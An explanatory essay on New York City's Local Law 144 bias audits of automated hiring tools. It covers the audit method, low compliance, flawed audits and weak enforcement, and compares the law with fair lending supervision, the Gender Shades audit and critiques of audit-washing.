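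New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a web page from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, lists three conditions for using such a tool. An auditor must have checked it for bias within the past year, information about the audit must be public, and candidates or employees must have received notice. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

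The employer, as deployer, must hire an independent auditor and post a summary of the results on its website. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Auditing Work* that the provider has no such duty, mainly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Violations carry penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

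If a tool decides who advances, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. Many tools only produce scores, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.05 / 0.15, or 0.33, but the published ratio is still 1. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

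Local Law 144 sets no passing score. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that number, and the law does not require it to change or abandon the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but other agencies enforce them. The city was relying on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid unfair employers and employers to want better tools.

Applicants have little power to play this part. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out by requesting another selection process. But Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that an employer need not provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Otherwise, applicants can be sure of avoiding the tool only by not applying.

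### Why a missing audit proves little

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies to a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. People who knew how the law was drafted told Groves and colleagues that AI providers and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition.

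In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. Only 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audit reports and 12 had posted notices.

The researchers could not conclude from this that employers were widely breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might believe that its tool falls outside it. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have decided to keep an audit private. It might have sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Only some of these are breaches. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that visibly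 comply but not those that break the law.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law evidently affected that employer's conduct, though nobody knows whether its human reviewers treat applicants more fairly. The sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it is weaker evidence about retail or warehouse work.

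Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results. At $1,500 a day, one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. A published impact ratio below 0.8 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors reported clients who had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Another employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, without giving a reason.

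Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. If employers with poor results tend not to publish, the published reports make hiring tools look fairer than they are, and the average published ratio could rise just because more of them have stopped publishing.

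### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits, each covering one tool and usually one type of job, in 44 reports from 31 organisations and at least 11 auditors. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although more than 98 percent reportedly use software to manage applications, which often includes automated screening. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to save copies.

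Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine in 386, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

Most of the reports used records of real applicants, but 16 percent used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group roughly the same result whatever the tool does, so such an audit contains no information about the tool. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

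Auditors may also pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports on tools from the provider HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, appeared to share some of the same analyses. Pooling can help an employer with few applicants. However, if one employer interviews the top half of applicants and another the top tenth, a pooled figure may not be accurate for either employer.

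Missing information about applicants was a more widespread problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. If *x* applicants are missing this information, a group's true selection rate lies between two limits:

selected / (known applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (known applicants + x)

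Both limits assume that everyone with missing data belongs to the group, but the lower limit assumes the tool rejected them all and the upper limit assumes it selected them all. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the published impact ratio for women is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The women's true selection rate could be as low as 45/120, or 37.5 percent, and as high as 65/120, or 54 percent. With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.08.

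By this method, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, because the missing applicants cannot all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants were distributed among the groups like the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent. Both figures show that a published ratio of 0.85 or 0.9 may be weak evidence that the true ratio is at least 0.8, though neither estimates how many tools discriminate.

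Some companies drew much stronger conclusions. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Auditors and their clients

Local Law 144 requires an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", but Cen and Alur note that it leaves the auditor to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found little agreement on what an auditor is. Some auditors only calculated the ratios. Others also prepared the client's data beforehand or advised on how to reduce a disparity, which a few considered incompatible with independence. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Another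 department of the employer carried out some early audits under Local Law 144. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) describe the whole field as "muddled and imprecise".

Auditors have some reason to work closely with clients. One told Groves and colleagues that helping clients manage their data made a better audit possible, and several said the law had given companies a reason to discuss and document how they used AI. But the first auditor also explained that cheating would be easy, because the city's guidance barely covers sampling: "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." The auditor said they would never do so, but readers of the published summary cannot check this.

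Auditors also struggled to get data. The employer has the legal duty, but the provider often holds the records, and confidentiality agreements between the two made them harder to obtain. Some clients had never recorded race or gender and believed this made bias impossible. One client without data on gender assumed that half its applicants were men because about half of Americans are. Auditors sometimes guessed race and gender from names, though the city's rules forbid it.

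The required calculation can also produce false alarms. Auditors must compare every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, which they can identify only after seeing the results. Suppose 100 people from each of seven racial and ethnic groups apply, and every applicant has a 40 percent chance of advancing. By chance alone, the highest group rate will average about 47 percent and the lowest about 33 percent, a ratio of roughly 0.7. A tool that gives every group the same chance would therefore often appear to break the four-fifths rule. The city lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data, which reduces this problem but mostly removes Indigenous applicants from the published results.

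### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not legal findings, but a few borderline cases can't explain so large a difference. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

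The city relied on complaints to find offenders, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Even a working hotline would probably have brought few cases, because applicants can rarely tell whether the law covers a tool.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, conduct interviews and ask for demonstrations of the tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study and a public report on how such tools affect employees. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings as evidence of significant gaps in enforcement.

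The same weakness affects the city's own use of AI. City & State (2026) reports on a separate state audit of city agencies. The city relies on these agencies to report their own AI tools. In response, the city's technology office said its latest annual list included a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, more tools, or both.

The Comptroller's criticism may already have changed the advice employers receive. DLA Piper tells them to list all their hiring software and to consider having lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a client withhold such advice from an opponent. Employers might correct faults this way, but the public would not learn what the lawyers had found.

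### Examiners who need no complaint

American lending is the main contrast. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders check their models for discrimination. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a permanent team for this work, and testing was a normal part of approving a model.

| | New York City's hiring law | Fair lending supervision |
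|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | An auditor whom the employer hires | The lender's own staff, sometimes with outside specialists |
| How the authorities get involved | Mainly through complaints | Routine examinations |
| What the public sees | A summary of impact ratios | Very little, because examinations are confidential |
| What can follow a poor result | Nothing under this law | Demands to fix the problem, then formal enforcement |

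Lenders usually begin by ranking models by risk, and they give the closest attention to those that decide who gets a loan. Staff then review each model's inputs. Some lenders sort these into green, yellow and red lists, banning the red inputs and studying the yellow ones further. For the riskiest models, lenders also compare outcomes across groups. They often lack data on race, so many adopted a method published by the CFPB for estimating it from surnames and addresses, but New York's auditors did not have permission to use such estimates.

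If the test reveals a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the disparity shrinks. Several interviewees said that this no longer works for complex models, probably because the remaining inputs contain much of the same information. A few instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

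Participants said that examinations, more than lawsuits, drove this work. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and a specialist who knew the insurance industry saw no regular testing there. These are opinions, but the participants had little reason to play down their employers' goodwill. The fear of an examination also limited the work. Lenders mostly tested for race and sex because that seemed to satisfy regulators, although the law protects other groups too.

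Regulators had never specified exactly how to test, so methods varied greatly. This let some lenders try better techniques and others do very little. One institution often skipped statistical tests on models with ordinary credit data because it was confident it could justify them. Another compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considered the risk low if the model did not widen the differences between groups.

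The fair lending team usually advises on a model but cannot stop it. An executive may reject a fairer alternative and accept the legal risk. Participants described constant arguments over how much performance to give up. In one example, modellers had a model that scored 0.50 on a measure of how well it separated defaulters from other borrowers, and they refused to replace it with one that scored 0.49. Yet some lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it. One participant asked why a loss too small to matter for safety should matter when the purpose was to reduce discrimination.

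Lenders' fear of breaking the law in another way made the work harder. They may not base decisions on race, so many hide all demographic data from the people who build models. At some lenders, the builders could not see the test results and were told only that they had to change the model, so they had to guess how.

Much of the work was also preparing documents to satisfy examiners. Staff wrote memos explaining why a disparity was justified and why the lender had rejected any alternatives. One engineer saw a large difference between lenders that wanted to show they were trying and lenders that wanted to find a better model.

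The interviews suggest that routine inspection makes organisations test their models, but they do not show how much borrowers benefited. Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from small lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their employers' work too favourably. The profit test of an online lending platform found that the platform's prices still did not match different groups' actual risk.

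This kind of supervision also depends on who runs the regulator. Even before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, it announced that it would no longer conduct bias examinations based solely on statistical evidence. Lenders may keep their testing teams for fear of lawsuits or a future government, but examinations are confidential, so outsiders would struggle to notice if the testing stopped.

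### Companies named in public

Outsiders can also put pressure on companies by publishing test results that name them. The best-known example is Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii in May 2017 and found that they made the most errors on women with darker skin. The auditors sent the results to the companies before publishing them in early 2018.

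Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The table shows the difference in error rates between the group each product served worst and the group it served best:

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
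|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

The second test added two companies. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women, and the product of Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5 percent. This suggests that naming the first three companies made a difference. The evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment would provide, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may also have improved from a worse starting point. The three named companies might have released better versions anyway, though their especially large gains for darker-skinned women suggest that they were responding to the audit.

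The conditions were also unusually favourable. The auditors could use the products as any customer could, wrong answers were easy to recognise, and the companies were competing for customers who could read the results. Correcting the fault also made the products more accurate overall. A job applicant usually cannot choose which tool an employer uses, and a lender may believe that a fairer model will cost it money, so publicity alone is likely to have less effect in hiring and lending. Whether anyone should use such software also remained an open question, since a more accurate product can still serve a harmful purpose.

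### Audits as false assurance

Goodman and Trehu argue in their German Marshall Fund paper on audit-washing that a bad audit can be worse than no audit. It lets an organisation accused of bias point to a certificate when it would otherwise have to answer the accusation, and customers, journalists and regulators may then stop asking. A law that requires audits but sets no standard for them could make this worse by giving official backing to certificates from bad audits.

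Some American companies had to obtain privacy assessments after settling with the Federal Trade Commission. These assessments checked a company against its own goals, not an outside standard. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against the company in several cases during the same period.

Hiring an honest auditor may not be enough either. Laura Murphy, previously an official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led an audit of Facebook's effects on civil rights, which the company (since renamed Meta) had commissioned in 2018. In their final report in 2020, the auditors called the company's decisions about some of President Trump's posts serious setbacks for civil rights. Facebook's chief operating officer welcomed the report but said the company would not make every change the auditors called for. The company had no obligation to do so, and it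 could still claim credit for commissioning auditors who had shown their independence.

Goodman and Trehu still support audits, but they want laws to specify who conducts an audit, what access the auditor has, what the audit covers, its purpose, and the standards it applies. Supporters of audits can add that financial auditing also needed professional rules and an authority to enforce them. On this view, New York City's experience is evidence against weak audit laws, not against auditing itself.

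Goodman and Trehu's warning fits much of what happened in New York, including the random scores, missing applicants and declarations that a tool had "passed". But two facts count against applying it to every audit there. More than half of the published audits disclosed at least one ratio below 0.8, which suggests they were not meant to hide problems. Some clients also confronted a disparity for the first time because an auditor had calculated it.

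Independence is a sensible remedy, but New York already required it, and the employer still chose and paid the auditor. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), who changed how private pollution auditors were chosen and paid in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. An audit of a hiring tool is harder to check than a chimney's emissions, but someone could repeat the calculation on the same applicants' records.

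An auditor who could demand the provider's records would have less need for test data or a client's guess about its applicants. But an employer could still decide that the law did not cover its tool, or keep the results to itself.

The fair lending interviews give supervision the strongest support of the three, because participants said that examinations made lenders do the work. But many lenders wrote documents mainly to satisfy the examiner, which is close to audit-washing with a different audience. A supervisor can also add to the false assurance. When New York City's department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, the other 31 had some reason to think their audits were in order.

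Researchers in New York could not tell whether an employer that had published no audit was breaking the law. Two changes would fix this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Using such a tool without a registered audit would then clearly be illegal. The agency would still need staff who could find unregistered tools and recognise a worthless audit.
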